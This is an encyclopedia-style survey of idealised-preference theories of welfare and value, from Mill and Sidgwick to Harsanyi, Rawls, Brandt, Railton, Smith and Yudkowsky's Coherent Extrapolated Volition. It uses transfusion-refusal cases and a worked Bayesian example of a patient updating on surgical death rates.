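# Idealised preferences and the correction of irrational or uninformed wishes

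## What is an idealised preference, and why would anyone need one?

An idealised preference is what a person would prefer after some specified improvement in her information, her reasoning or both. Philosophers use the notion in theories of welfare, ethics and value because people often want things as a result of a mistake. Suppose a patient refuses a safe operation that would cure her. She believes that it kills most of the people who have it, and she would rather live with her illness than die in surgery. If she learned the true figures and believed them, she would ask for the operation. Her actual preference is to refuse it, and her idealised preference is to have it. We then need to decide which preference counts when we ask what is good for her.

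In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi considers a man who wants the wrong drug for his pneumonia, and chooses the man's idealised preference over his actual one. This choice leaves open what a doctor may do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, someone can hold a demanding view about what makes a life go well and still forbid all interference with people's own choices. A surgeon may therefore be bound by a patient's refusal of an operation, even though the refusal is bad for the patient.

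### Preference, belief and utility

A belief is a view about how things are, and it can be true or false. A preference ranks one option above another, and it shows in what a person chooses or says she would choose. Preferences depend on desires. An ultimate desire (many philosophers say "intrinsic") is for something for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is for something as a means. The patient wants to stay out of the operating theatre only because she wants to stay alive. Correcting her false belief would remove the instrumental desire but not the wish to live.

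Jevons and other nineteenth-century writers used "utility" to mean an amount of happiness. Harsanyi explains that modern economists treat it as a convenient mathematical representation of what people prefer. Suppose a man prefers coffee to tea and tea to nothing, and we assign 10 to coffee and 0 to nothing. If he is indifferent between tea for certain and an 80 per cent chance of coffee with a 20 per cent chance of nothing, then tea gets 8. The full set of such numbers is his utility function, which represents how strongly he prefers one outcome to another as well as how he ranks them.

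Beliefs come in degrees too. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering some evidence. A posterior is the probability she gives it after using that evidence to revise the prior by Bayes' rule, the formula for such revisions. The patient has a high prior that the operation would kill her, but a reliable record of how earlier patients fared would leave her with a much lower posterior.

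These terms help explain her case. How much she favours an act depends on how much she likes each possible outcome and how probable she thinks it is. Her utilities are ordinary, since she prefers health to illness and illness to death, and her only mistake is about the probability. Correcting it reverses her preference about the operation without changing any of her ultimate desires. Much of the appeal of idealisation comes from cases like hers, where the correction doesn't require the person to give up anything she cares about.

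### What can be wrong with a preference

The simplest defect a preference can have is that it rests on a false belief. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, David Sobel (2009) imagines a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail.

Someone can also lack information without believing anything false. Sobel's example is a person who would love pineapple but has no wish to taste it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more serious example, an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He can now stay in the monastery or leave to work as a cook or a gardener, and he stays because he has no conception of the other two lives. A page of facts about gardening would hardly be enough for him to understand a gardener's life. For this reason, influential accounts of a "fully informed" person require her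 to know the facts about an option and to grasp what it would be like to live through it.

People can reason badly even when they have all the facts. A man knows that his tablets work only if he finishes the course, and he knows that he always stops halfway, yet he expects them to cure him. His mistake is still a false belief, but he could have avoided it without learning anything new. Incoherent preferences are a different problem. Suppose a tenant prefers the large flat to the near one, the near one to the cheap one, and the cheap one to the large one. He would pay a little for each swap and end up with the flat he started with and less money. To be coherent, he must drop at least one of these preferences, but no fact shows that any one of them is mistaken, and logic alone doesn't determine which to drop.

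Fear and depression temporarily distort preferences. A patient who asked for surgery last week may panic, refuse it, and want it again by evening. Sometimes the emotion works by making the danger seem more likely than it is, but it can also distort a preference without changing any belief. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, describes a man who drinks champagne knowing that it will disagree with him. He foresees the consequences but does not feel them in advance, so they don't move him enough. Depression can work in either way. It can convince a person that no treatment will help, which is an error of belief if the prediction is false, or it can make recovery unappealing without changing what the person expects from treatment.

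A preference can also be troubling because of how it formed. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, writes of young people whose work and company give them no chance to exercise their higher tastes. They end up attached to inferior pleasures because these are the only ones they can get, or the only ones they can still enjoy. Later writers call such wants adaptive preferences. A person who has them may have every fact right and reason well, so it is far from obvious that she is making an error. Giving up some desires even seems sensible. Sidgwick observes that a prudent man learns to stop longing for fine weather or great wealth. But he still thinks these things good, whereas the people Mill describes may have lost that judgement along with the desire.

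Some very strange wants would also survive more facts and better logic. John Rawls's example is a person whose overriding aim is to count blades of grass. He may accept that the count is useless and interests nobody, and his aim could still pass any test that consists only of facts and logic, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing welfare utility and quality of life* notes. Chris Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, warns against solving this by making it part of idealisation that a person wants the right things. The theorist would then have already decided what is good by some other route, and the person's desires would no longer help to determine it, so the conditions for idealising her have to be value-neutral.

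### Three jobs for idealised preferences

How much the stubborn cases matter depends on what the idealised preference is used for. Some theorists use it to define a person's good, also called her well-being or welfare, which is what is ultimately good for her, as opposed to what is beautiful or morally admirable. On the theories that Sobel defends, a thing benefits someone because she would want it if she were informed, so her informed desire is more than a sign that the thing would benefit her.

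The patient who refuses the operation is a weaker case for idealised preferences than she seemed. Heathwood considers someone who wants to eat a dish without knowing that it will cause a severe allergic reaction. A theory that counts only actual desires can explain why he had better not eat it, because the reaction will frustrate many of his other desires, such as being free of pain and playing golf. Likewise, the patient wants to live and be well, and refusing the operation works against both desires, so the theory can explain why she had better accept it without appealing to a hypothetical self.

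The monk is a better argument for idealising, because information might give him an ultimate desire that he does not now have in any form. Philosophers disagree about whether satisfying that desire would benefit him. Sobel holds that the person with no desire for pineapple could still benefit from eating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says instead that desire theories should count only desires people actually have, since giving someone a thing he merely would want satisfies no desire. Sobel's verdict about pineapple is more natural, but it needs an explanation of how a desire that nobody has can make anything good.

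Utilitarians have a different use for idealised preferences. A preference utilitarian holds that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects, so she has to decide which preferences to count. If she counts actual ones, she must accept that a hospital does some good each time it satisfies a preference that rests on a patient's mistake. Harsanyi therefore wanted ethics and welfare economics to use informed preferences. Economists had turned from pleasure to preference partly because they could infer preferences from choices, whereas pleasure is hard to measure. But nobody can observe what a person would choose under conditions that do not hold, and Harsanyi grants that informed preferences are theoretical constructs.

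A utilitarian can count a preference even if satisfying it doesn't benefit the person who holds it. Heathwood recounts Derek Parfit's case of a man who meets a sick stranger, strongly hopes the stranger will recover and never hears of him again. The stranger recovers. The man's hope wasn't based on a mistake, and a utilitarian might well count it, but Parfit found it implausible that the recovery made the man's own life better.

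The most ambitious use of idealised preferences is in metaethics, the study of what evaluative claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1999) counts a thing as a value exactly when people in ideal conditions would be disposed to value it. This covers anything that can have value, including a painting that does nobody any good, and it reduces facts about value to facts about human psychology. Lewis admits he is uncomfortable that his theory comes close to implying that other things would have been valuable if people had been differently disposed. Michael Smith (1989) offers a theory of the same type for moral rightness alone and does not think it competes with Lewis's. Someone could accept an informed-desire theory of welfare and still reject both of these theories.

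### Mill, Sidgwick and Firth

All three uses have roots in older work. Mill asked what makes one pleasure more valuable than another, apart from its amount, and left the answer to competent judges, people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, regardless of any feeling of moral obligation to prefer it, that one is more desirable. Where they differ, the majority decides. A contented fool's disagreement doesn't count, because he knows only his own side. When someone who once enjoyed poetry gives it up for drink, Mill answers that the person must first have lost the capacity for poetry. That answer makes the test rather too hard to challenge, because it disqualifies as judges the people whose choices seem to count against it.

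Sidgwick began from Thomas Hobbes's view that a man calls good whatever he desires, and narrowed it to what a man desires for himself and for its own sake. Even such a desire shows only apparent good, because its object may disappoint him when he gets it. Sidgwick therefore asked what a person would desire if he had a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual, of what getting it would be like. To determine a person's good on the whole, the forecast must also include every consequence.

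Sidgwick recognised that a man may choose badly and never regret it, because some conduct changes what people are able to want. He may live until death as a contented pig when he might have been something better. Sidgwick therefore defined a man's future good on the whole from the standpoint of the present, as what he would now desire and seek if he accurately foresaw, and fully realised in imagination, the consequences of every course open to him. He noted that this definition contains only facts, actual or hypothetical, and no judgement of value. He considered it admissible but preferred another because, according to common sense, he thought, the calm desire for one's own good has authority over conflicting impulses. He therefore took a person's good to be what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason. He defined good without qualification as what a rational being with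 equal concern for all existence would desire.

Roderick Firth gave that impartial standpoint its best-known modern form in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). On his analysis, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. According to a summary hosted by EPFL, the Swiss technical university, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, can imagine everything vividly, has no personal stake, is not swayed by passions, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. The observer's knowledge must exclude moral facts, because it would be circular to define rightness by the reactions of someone who already knew which acts were right.

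*On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) explains that, on theories of this kind, the observer's approval makes an act right rather than detecting a rightness that was already there. It also defends Firth against the complaint that no human could take up the observer's viewpoint. Firth was saying what rightness is, not advising anyone to deliberate by pretending to be omniscient. People who want to know what the observer would approve of can use ordinary means, such as gathering facts and letting others point out biases they cannot see in themselves.

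## How do the main models turn actual preferences into idealised ones?

To idealise a preference, a theorist has to decide what to change about the person and which of the changed person's wishes to count. These decisions matter a great deal in the case of a man who is bleeding heavily after a road accident. He accepts his doctors' prediction that he will recover with a blood transfusion and die without one. He refuses the transfusion because he believes that God denies the afterlife to anyone who receives another person's blood. He wants to live and see his children grow up, but he wants even more to be reunited with his dead wife.

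Suppose for now that he is wrong about blood. Either there is no afterlife, or a transfusion makes no difference to who reaches it.

### Correcting the facts

Harsanyi gave one version of his model in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, a 1977 essay reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He starts from a principle he calls preference autonomy, which holds that a person's own wants and preferences are the only ultimate criterion of what is good or bad for that person. This seems to rule out calling any want a mistake. His solution is to criticise some of a person's preferences by appeal to others that the same person would have.

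Harsanyi starts with a person's "manifest" preferences, the ones shown in behaviour, even if they rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. He then imagines that the person has all the relevant factual information, reasons with the greatest possible care and is in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. The person's "true" preferences are the ones they would have under those conditions. Harsanyi doesn't describe this state of mind any further, so a believer and a sceptic could still disagree about whether, say, religious awe helps or hinders rational choice.

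In his 1992 working paper, Harsanyi renamed these preferences "informed" and proposed a factual-assumptions model to explain how information changes them. Someone who compares two options by reflecting on them picks out features she finds desirable, either for themselves or as means to something else. Her attitudes determine how much each feature matters to her. She then makes assumptions about which option has which features, and judges which option she has stronger reasons to prefer. In Harsanyi's example, she is choosing between two concerts and cares about the quality of the music, her musical education and perhaps the chance of meeting her friends. Her preference is informed only if her assumptions match the facts and leave out nothing important.

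The man who refuses blood compares his options on two features, more years with his children and reunion with his wife. He assumes that the transfusion would give him the years but prevent the reunion. Reunion matters more to him, so he refuses. Once he has the facts, he realises that his choice about blood doesn't affect whether he sees his wife again. The options now differ only in the years with his children, so he asks for the transfusion. He would do so however strongly he longed for his wife, because that longing no longer gives him a reason to prefer either option.

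Correct information is the same for everyone, so Harsanyi concludes that people's informed preferences can differ only because their attitudes do. He traces attitudes to temperament, personal experience and social influence, and his procedure doesn't change them. It therefore keeps a taste that someone picked up from a narrow upbringing, unless that taste depends on a false assumption.

Harsanyi does not treat behaviour as conclusive evidence of what somebody prefers. An addict may decide after careful reflection that he would be better off without his drug, and then take it anyway when he feels the urge. If he seeks medical help, Harsanyi accepts that his real preference is to stop. If careful reflection had led him to the opposite conclusion, Harsanyi would accept that too. He would likewise let patients who are dying in pain decide whether to take painkillers. Most will presumably want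 to continue with them, but Freud refused strong ones in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly.

Harsanyi also discards what he calls spurious preferences. Some come from compulsion, as when a man washes his hands very often for no obvious reason. Others come from self-deception, as when someone convinces himself that he likes whatever is fashionable. Suppose the man in the transfusion case no longer believes that blood will harm him and judges that he would be better off with the transfusion, but recoils in dread whenever the nurse brings the bag. Harsanyi would presumably treat the dread as he treats the addict's craving, and count the man's considered judgement as his preference.

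Harsanyi adds a further filter that applies only when a utilitarian adds up everyone's utilities to find what is best for society. It excludes preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they would survive full information. For example, a patient might refuse blood purely so that his brother, who caused the accident, will feel guilty for life. Even if the patient has his facts right, his wish gets no weight in the social total. In his 1977 essay, Harsanyi argues that our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help him hurt another.

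Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, reports that some philosophers resist this exclusion, arguing that what is good for a person is separate from what is morally good. They have a point against anyone who uses the exclusion to define welfare, but Harsanyi uses it only in calculating the social total. A more serious problem for Harsanyi is that he wants a general theory of which interests are legitimate and admits he doesn't have one.

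### Choosing a whole life

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls idealises a plan of life, whereas Harsanyi idealises single comparisons. Rawls holds that a person's good depends on the most rational plan for that person to follow. A few formal rules eliminate the worst plans by favouring those that use effective means, achieve more of the person's aims without sacrificing others, and are more likely to succeed. Several plans usually remain, and the person chooses among them by what Rawls calls deliberative rationality, an idea he takes from Sidgwick. With accurate and complete knowledge, the person considers what it would be like to carry out each plan and picks the one that would best realise his more fundamental desires.

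Rawls's account at first gives the same result as Harsanyi's for the man in hospital. If he knew that blood was harmless, any plan that included bringing up his children would also include the transfusion. But Rawls distinguishes a plan that is rational given all the facts from one that is rational given what the person has been able to learn. If everyone the man trusts has taught him that accepting blood leads to damnation, and he has reasoned carefully from what they taught him, his refusal could be what Rawls calls subjectively rational, although it is bad for him. He would have been unlucky in what he was taught and would have nothing to reproach himself with. Harsanyi would simply class the refusal as a mistaken preference.

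Rawls and Harsanyi disagree more sharply about a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. Rawls accepts that counting grass is this man's good if his most rational plan contains it. Harsanyi replies that the more pointless and incomprehensible a pursuit seems, the more plausible it is that a psychological disturbance is causing it, and he is certain that one is here. He can then discard the wish as spurious, but this brings him close to judging an aim by its content, which his own principle of preference autonomy was supposed to prevent.

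### Whose facts?

We could easily correct the man's belief about blood because we stipulated that it was false, which his doctors can't do. If complete information includes the truth about the afterlife, Harsanyi's 1977 definition and Rawls's account of a person's good both give a conditional answer. The man's idealised preference is to have the transfusion if he is wrong about God and to refuse it if he is right. Anyone who wants an unconditional answer must first take a side on a religious question.

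In a footnote to his 1992 paper, Harsanyi writes that nobody has direct access to correct information, so anyone who works out another person's informed preferences must rely on the best information he has. A sceptical doctor will conclude that the man's informed preference is to have the blood, and a member of his congregation will conclude that it is to refuse. When the man works out his own informed preference, he uses the same information that he used to form his actual one, and Harsanyi accepts that the two must coincide. The man can therefore use the idea to recognise a past mistake but not one he is making now.

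Fumagalli deals with the problem by defending theories of welfare that depend on the preferences people can form from accurate information and considered judgement. He rejects theories that depend on what people would prefer if they had complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. The preferences he relies on may be incompletely informed and partly inconsistent, and how much information a person needs can vary with the choice she faces. On this approach, the doctors could tell the man what they know about the treatment, give him any evidence that bears on the teaching about blood, and ask him to think it over calmly. They wouldn't have to settle whether God objects to transfusions. If the man still refused, his refusal might well count as a preference of this kind. But somebody has to decide how much information is enough, and in this case that decision may determine whether his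 refusal counts.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt limits the relevant information to what the science of the person's day accepts, together with what publicly accessible evidence and the principles of logic support. If nothing in that information supports the teaching about blood, a man guided by that information has no ground for treating a transfusion as a threat to the reunion. Brandt can reach this result without claiming to know what happens after death, but he also has to accept that the same desire could be rational in one century and irrational in another.

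### Testing a desire by exposure

Brandt's more distinctive idea concerns ultimate desires. He thinks that people acquire many of them by conditioning, and that some of this conditioning goes wrong. A child bitten by one dog may grow into an adult who dreads all dogs while knowing that most are harmless. Brandt's remedy is to make the facts she already knows affect her desire to avoid dogs, rather than to give her new facts.

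In the procedure Brandt calls cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a time when it can affect the desire being tested. Nobody may influence her with moral language, personal authority, rewards or punishments. Under Brandt's test, quoted by Murphy (1999), a desire is rational if it would survive this process or the process would produce it, and irrational if it cannot survive "clear and repeated judgments about established facts".

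Brandt intended the test for practical use. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who is offered a job in Los Angeles and should ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy.

In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper explains that Brandt's procedure works mainly on idiosyncratic associations from childhood and on responses that have spread from their original cause to things that resemble it. An adult's dread of dogs, for example, would probably fade if she repeatedly pictured how ordinary dogs behave. Brandt counts any desire that survives the procedure as rational. He doesn't protect any desire in advance, however central it is to the person, or condemn any desire for its content.

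Suppose the man who has given up his belief about blood still dreads it because of sermons he heard as a boy. Harsanyi would go by the man's considered judgement that he would be better off with the transfusion. On Brandt's test, the dread is irrational if it would fade after the man repeatedly and vividly pictured the blood going into his arm and doing nothing but good. If no amount of repetition would shift it, the dread is rational and counts against the transfusion. Two patients with the same beliefs and the same judgement could therefore get different verdicts on Brandt's test, because one heard more frightening sermons and his dread would not fade.

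Brandt chose this feature deliberately. In a passage Piper quotes, he explains that he wanted the definition to "keep some touch with reality", so a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure would actually diminish it. Piper objects that the definition separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational desires from irrational ones.

Harsanyi attacks the same feature with the case of an addict. If the addict's craving survives Brandt's therapy, it is a rational desire, and Harsanyi takes this to mean that the addict no longer needs to worry about it. He asks why anyone should let an arbitrary psychological procedure overrule his own judgement that he would be better off without the habit. An addict whose craving survives could still try medication or hypnosis. Harsanyi's reading is rather harsh, because the addict's wish to be free of the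 drug might also survive the therapy, and Brandt could then weigh one rational desire against the other. But the result would depend on how strong each desire was after the therapy, and the craving may well be stronger.

### Asking the ideal self for advice

In the models so far, the improved person chooses for himself, but the improvement may change what he needs. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and enjoyed proving complicated theorems. The informed self wants to tackle a hard mathematical problem, but we can learn very little from this about what would be good for the labourer.

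Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives a neater example of the same difficulty. A person who knows everything does not want more information. If we went by what he wants for himself, we would have to conclude that information does not benefit his ignorant counterpart, who may badly need it.

Railton begins with an actual person, A, and imagines an improved version of him, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, reasons faultlessly about means and ends, and has full information about A's body, psychology, circumstances and history. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition, rather than what A+ would want for himself. A himself is unchanged, so A+ has to take A's ignorance, tastes and limitations into account.

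Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, whereas clear fluids would soon help. Lonnie-Plus, the idealised Lonnie, knows all this and knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find the clear fluids. He would still want Lonnie to want them, so on Railton's account they are what is good for Lonnie, whatever Lonnie-Plus would like to drink himself.

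According to Railton, facts about Lonnie's constitution and circumstances determine what is good for him, and they also explain why a fully informed adviser would want it. The adviser's wanting it does not make it good. Railton compares this with radioactive decay. If an event has an objective probability of one fifth, an ideally informed observer would assign it one fifth, but his assigning that figure isn't what makes it correct. Firth's theory reverses this order of explanation, since it holds that the ideal observer's approval makes an act right.

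Rosati (1995) applies the label "ideal adviser" to Rawls and Brandt as well as to Railton, while Fumagalli reserves it for theories in which the idealised person wants something on behalf of the actual one. The narrower usage is more helpful here, because what an idealised person wants for themselves can differ from what they want for the actual person.

The adviser of the man in hospital knows that blood is harmless and would accept a transfusion if he needed one himself. But he has to consider what he would want in the position of the actual man, who may go home convinced that he has lost his wife for ever. The adviser might well think that a life with the children is worth a few years of misery, particularly if the conviction is likely to weaken. If it would torment the man until he died, the adviser might want him to refuse after all. Railton's model can therefore give a different result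 from correcting the man's belief and asking him again, because the adviser is advising a man who still holds the false belief.

Harsanyi could reach the same result without an adviser. He discusses a case from the philosopher James Griffin, in which someone dislikes caviar but would love it once he had trained his palate. Griffin's description suggests that this person has an informed preference for caviar. Harsanyi answers that he has an informed preference for caviar with a trained palate, and no liking for it with an untrained one. In the same way, we can separate a transfusion followed by relief from one followed by years of dread, and ask for the man's informed preference about each. If we describe the options finely enough, we no longer need Railton's adviser for much of what he is meant to do.

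Shemmer points out that Railton gives the adviser no rule for getting from what he wants for himself to what he wants for his actual self. If an adviser wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we would suspect him of a perverse wish rather than conclude that hard work was good for the actual person. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because to be benevolent towards someone is to want his well-being, which the theory was meant to define.

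Shemmer also supposes that someone's ideal self goes through a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. If we reverse the transfusion case, the patient has no objection to blood, but his ideal self has converted to a faith that forbids it and wants him to refuse. It would be unreasonable for the patient to refuse. Shemmer therefore proposes that the ideal self may want only what it could in principle justify to the actual person, or to someone that person has good reason to trust. He argues that even with this restriction, the results don't match the ordinary idea of well-being.

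Railton does not rule out ultimate desires on moral grounds. He thinks it would be wishful thinking to deny that some people may, by nature, need distasteful things in order to flourish. When a desire is cruel, he prefers to call it morally bad and leave open whether satisfying it would be good for the person who has it. Harsanyi's treatment of malice also separates the moral objection from the question of what the malicious person prefers.

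### Requiring agreement

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith uses a similar kind of advice to explain what people have reason to do. A person has a reason to do something if she would want herself to do it, in her actual circumstances, if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Deliberating correctly includes trying to make one's ultimate desires fit together. A person may acquire a new ultimate desire because it makes sense of several she already has, or lose one that doesn't fit with the rest.

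This matters for a third version of the man in hospital, who has no view about the afterlife. He regards taking in another person's blood as a desecration of his body and wants to avoid it for its own sake. Facts about transfusions or heaven need not change this desire. Harsanyi and Rawls would let him weigh it against his wish to see his children grow up, and he might still refuse the transfusion.

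Smith would also ask whether the desire fits with the man's other desires. Suppose he would happily accept a transplanted heart, and in everything else he puts saving a life above keeping the body pure. He could make his desires more coherent either by dropping his objection to blood or by objecting to the heart as well, and coherence alone doesn't determine which he should choose.

Smith thinks fully rational people would converge in what they want. On his view, a reason exists only if they would all want the same thing done in exactly the same circumstances. Those circumstances include a person's tastes, so a man who likes beer and a man who likes wine can have reasons to go to different bars. But the man offered blood has no reason to accept or refuse it if fully rational people would disagree about what someone in his position should do. Harsanyi or Rawls could still give him an answer,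 because they ask only what he himself would want.

Smith supports his expectation of convergence by observing that moral argument tends to produce agreement. That is weak evidence about disputes over sacred things, where centuries of argument have often produced none. Smith can reply that the people arguing were not fully rational, but then it is hard to see what evidence could count against him.

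In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky combined idealisation with agreement to propose an aim for an artificial intelligence powerful enough to reshape the world. He starts with a man who asks for one of two boxes because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in the other. The man would want the other box if he knew this. Up to this point, the idea is the same as Harsanyi's.

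Yudkowsky then extends this idea to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed, and stopping it from doing something would take less agreement than getting it to act.

If the man is ashamed of his doubts and wishes his faith were firmer, a version of him who was more the person he wished to be might refuse more resolutely. Greater knowledge could instead make him more willing to accept blood. Yudkowsky gives no fixed formula for combining these changes, and wants the extrapolation to proceed as people would themselves wish it to. The AI would not act on one man's extrapolated wish alone. If humanity's extrapolated wishes about blood conflicted, the AI would have no mandate to impose a transfusion, though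 people might still agree that patients should decide for themselves.

### What each model corrects

In the table, "vividness" means a separate requirement that the person imagine the facts as well as know them.

| Model | Facts | Vividness | Logic | Ultimate desires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or informed preferences | All relevant facts, or in the 1992 version the best information of whoever applies the definition | No separate requirement | Yes | Kept, except for compulsive or self-deceived ones |
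| Deliberative rationality | Complete knowledge of the situation and of where each plan leads | Yes, what it would be like to live out each plan | Yes | Mostly kept, with the more fundamental ones deciding between plans |
| Cognitive psychotherapy | What science and public evidence support at the time | Yes, repeatedly | Yes | Changed wherever repeated exposure would remove or create a desire |
| Ideal adviser | Everything about the person and his circumstances, known to the adviser only | Yes, for the adviser | Yes, reasoning about means and ends | No test of content, and only the adviser's wishes for the actual person count |
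| Convergence of fully rational desires | All relevant truths and no false beliefs | Yes, as part of deliberation | Yes, including coherence among desires | Added or dropped for coherence, and they give reasons only if all fully rational people would agree |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | More knowledge than people now have | No separate requirement | Yes, through faster thinking | Moved towards those of the people we wish we were, and acted on only where they agree |

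## How does Bayesian updating correct an uninformed preference?

Most of the models so far assume that a person already has all the relevant facts. A real patient gets evidence piecemeal, and it usually leaves her unsure. Bayesian decision theory specifies how far a given piece of evidence should change her beliefs, and whether that change is enough to reverse her choice. We can work this out for the patient who refuses a safe operation if we make her fear a little milder and suppose she expects 30 per cent of patients to die.

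### Probabilities change and utilities stay

Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, sets out the standard theory in terms of states, outcomes and acts. A state is a way the world might be, an outcome is something the agent ultimately cares about, and an act leads to a particular outcome in each state. The agent has a probability for every state and a utility for every outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability:

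EU(act) = sum over all states of P(state) × U(outcome of the act in that state)

A rational agent chooses an act with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the patient values a cure at 1, living with her disease at 0.8 and death at 0. The 1 and the 0 fix the scale, and the 0.8 means that she is indifferent between living with the disease and an 80 per cent chance of cure with a 20 per cent chance of death. Suppose also that the operation either cures or kills. If she thinks her probability of dying is d, accepting is worth (1 − d) × 1 + d × 0 = 1 − d, and refusing is worth 0.8, so she should accept if d is below 20 per cent. She thinks it is 30 per cent, so accepting is worth only 0.7 to her and she refuses.

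Evidence enters through Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H once the agent has learned E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

Suppose the patient considers only two death rates possible, 10 per cent with probability one third and 40 per cent with probability two thirds. Her overall probability of dying is then 30 per cent. She hears that one randomly chosen patient survived. She multiplies the prior for each rate by the chance of survival at that rate, then divides each product by the sum of the two so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

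| Death rate | Prior | Chance of a survival | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 40% | 2/3 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.70 | 1 |

The survival was more likely at the lower death rate, so she now considers that rate more probable. Her estimate of her chance of dying has fallen from 30 to about 27 per cent, and she still refuses.

The calculation did not change the values 1, 0.8 and 0. Neth assumes, as most decision theorists do, that an agent's utility function stays the same while she learns. Evidence changes her probabilities, which changes the expected utility of each act and so may change which act she prefers. This formalises Harsanyi's idea that information corrects a person's factual assumptions without changing her basic attitudes.

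### The patient reads the surgical record

The true death rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so a realistic prior has to spread probability over the whole range. Statisticians often use a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible rates whose shape depends on two numbers. In the patient's case, the first number acts as a count of deaths and the second as a count of survivals. Beta(1,1) is flat, so every rate is equally likely. Raising the first number moves the curve towards higher death rates, and raising the second moves it towards lower ones. Raising both makes the curve narrower, because someone who has seen many cases is surer of the rate.

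Let the patient's prior be Beta(3,7), the same as that of someone who began with the flat curve and then heard of two deaths and six survivals. The mean of a Beta distribution is the first number divided by the sum of the two, so her mean is 3/10, or 30 per cent. Her prior gives a probability of about 26 per cent to death rates below her threshold of 20 per cent, so she isn't certain that the operation is too dangerous for her.

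Now her doctor shows her a record of 100 operations in which 5 patients died. If the true death rate were 5 per cent, the probability of exactly 5 deaths would be about 18 per cent. If it were 30 per cent, the probability would be less than one in a billion. By Bayes' rule, she therefore moves nearly all of her probability to the lower rates. *Conjugate priors* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022) explains that a Beta prior combined with a count of this kind always gives another Beta distribution, so she only has to add the 5 deaths to her first number and the 95 survivals to her second. Her posterior is Beta(8,102), with a mean of 8/110, or about 7.3 per cent. Accepting is now worth about 0.927 to her, against 0.8 for refusing, so she accepts.

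Her estimate falls between her prior mean of 30 per cent and the 5 per cent in the record, but much closer to the record, because her prior counts for only 10 cases and the record for 100. Six survivals in a row would have been enough to change her mind, since they would have given her Beta(3,13), with a mean just under 19 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the record is unbiased and that her own operation would resemble those in it. If the hospital leaves out patients who die after going home, or if she is much frailer than the others, 5 deaths in 100 are weaker evidence of her own risk, and a good Bayesian would allow for that. People often fail to do so, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists neglecting a source's bias among the common ways they misjudge inconclusive evidence.

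### Preferences that information leaves alone

Suppose a second patient has the same prior but finds her disease only a minor nuisance. She assigns living with it a utility of 0.97, so she should accept only if the death rate is below 3 per cent. The true rate is 5 per cent, and if she knew this for certain, accepting would be worth 0.95 to her and she would still refuse.

An unlucky sample could mislead her for a while. If she saw 100 operations without a death, her estimate would fall to about 2.7 per cent and she would accept. But such a record is very rare when the true rate is 5 per cent. As she saw more operations, her estimate would settle near 5 per cent and she would go back to refusing. Her refusal is therefore her informed preference. A doctor who thinks it foolish may be objecting to how little she minds the disease.

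The two patients refuse the same operation with the same belief about its danger, but only one of them is making a mistake. A false belief makes a preference mistaken only if it puts the person on the wrong side of her own threshold. If the true rate were 22 per cent, the first patient's estimate of 30 per cent would be well off, but learning the truth would give her no reason to change her mind. Anyone who sees only the two refusals can't tell which patient needs the record, because either belief or utility could be behind them.

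### Good's theorem

The first patient's refusal was rational on the evidence she had, and so was her later acceptance, which raises the question of why the later preference should count for more. The philosopher A. J. Ayer raised a similar puzzle about probability in 1957. A horse may have one probability of winning relative to a little evidence and another relative to a lot. If both probabilities are correct relative to their own evidence, it isn't obvious why anyone should prefer to base a bet on the second.

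The statistician I. J. Good answered Ayer in a three-page note in 1967. He proved that if an agent can make a free observation before she chooses, observing first has at least as high an expected utility as choosing at once, by her own present probabilities and utilities. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the proof.

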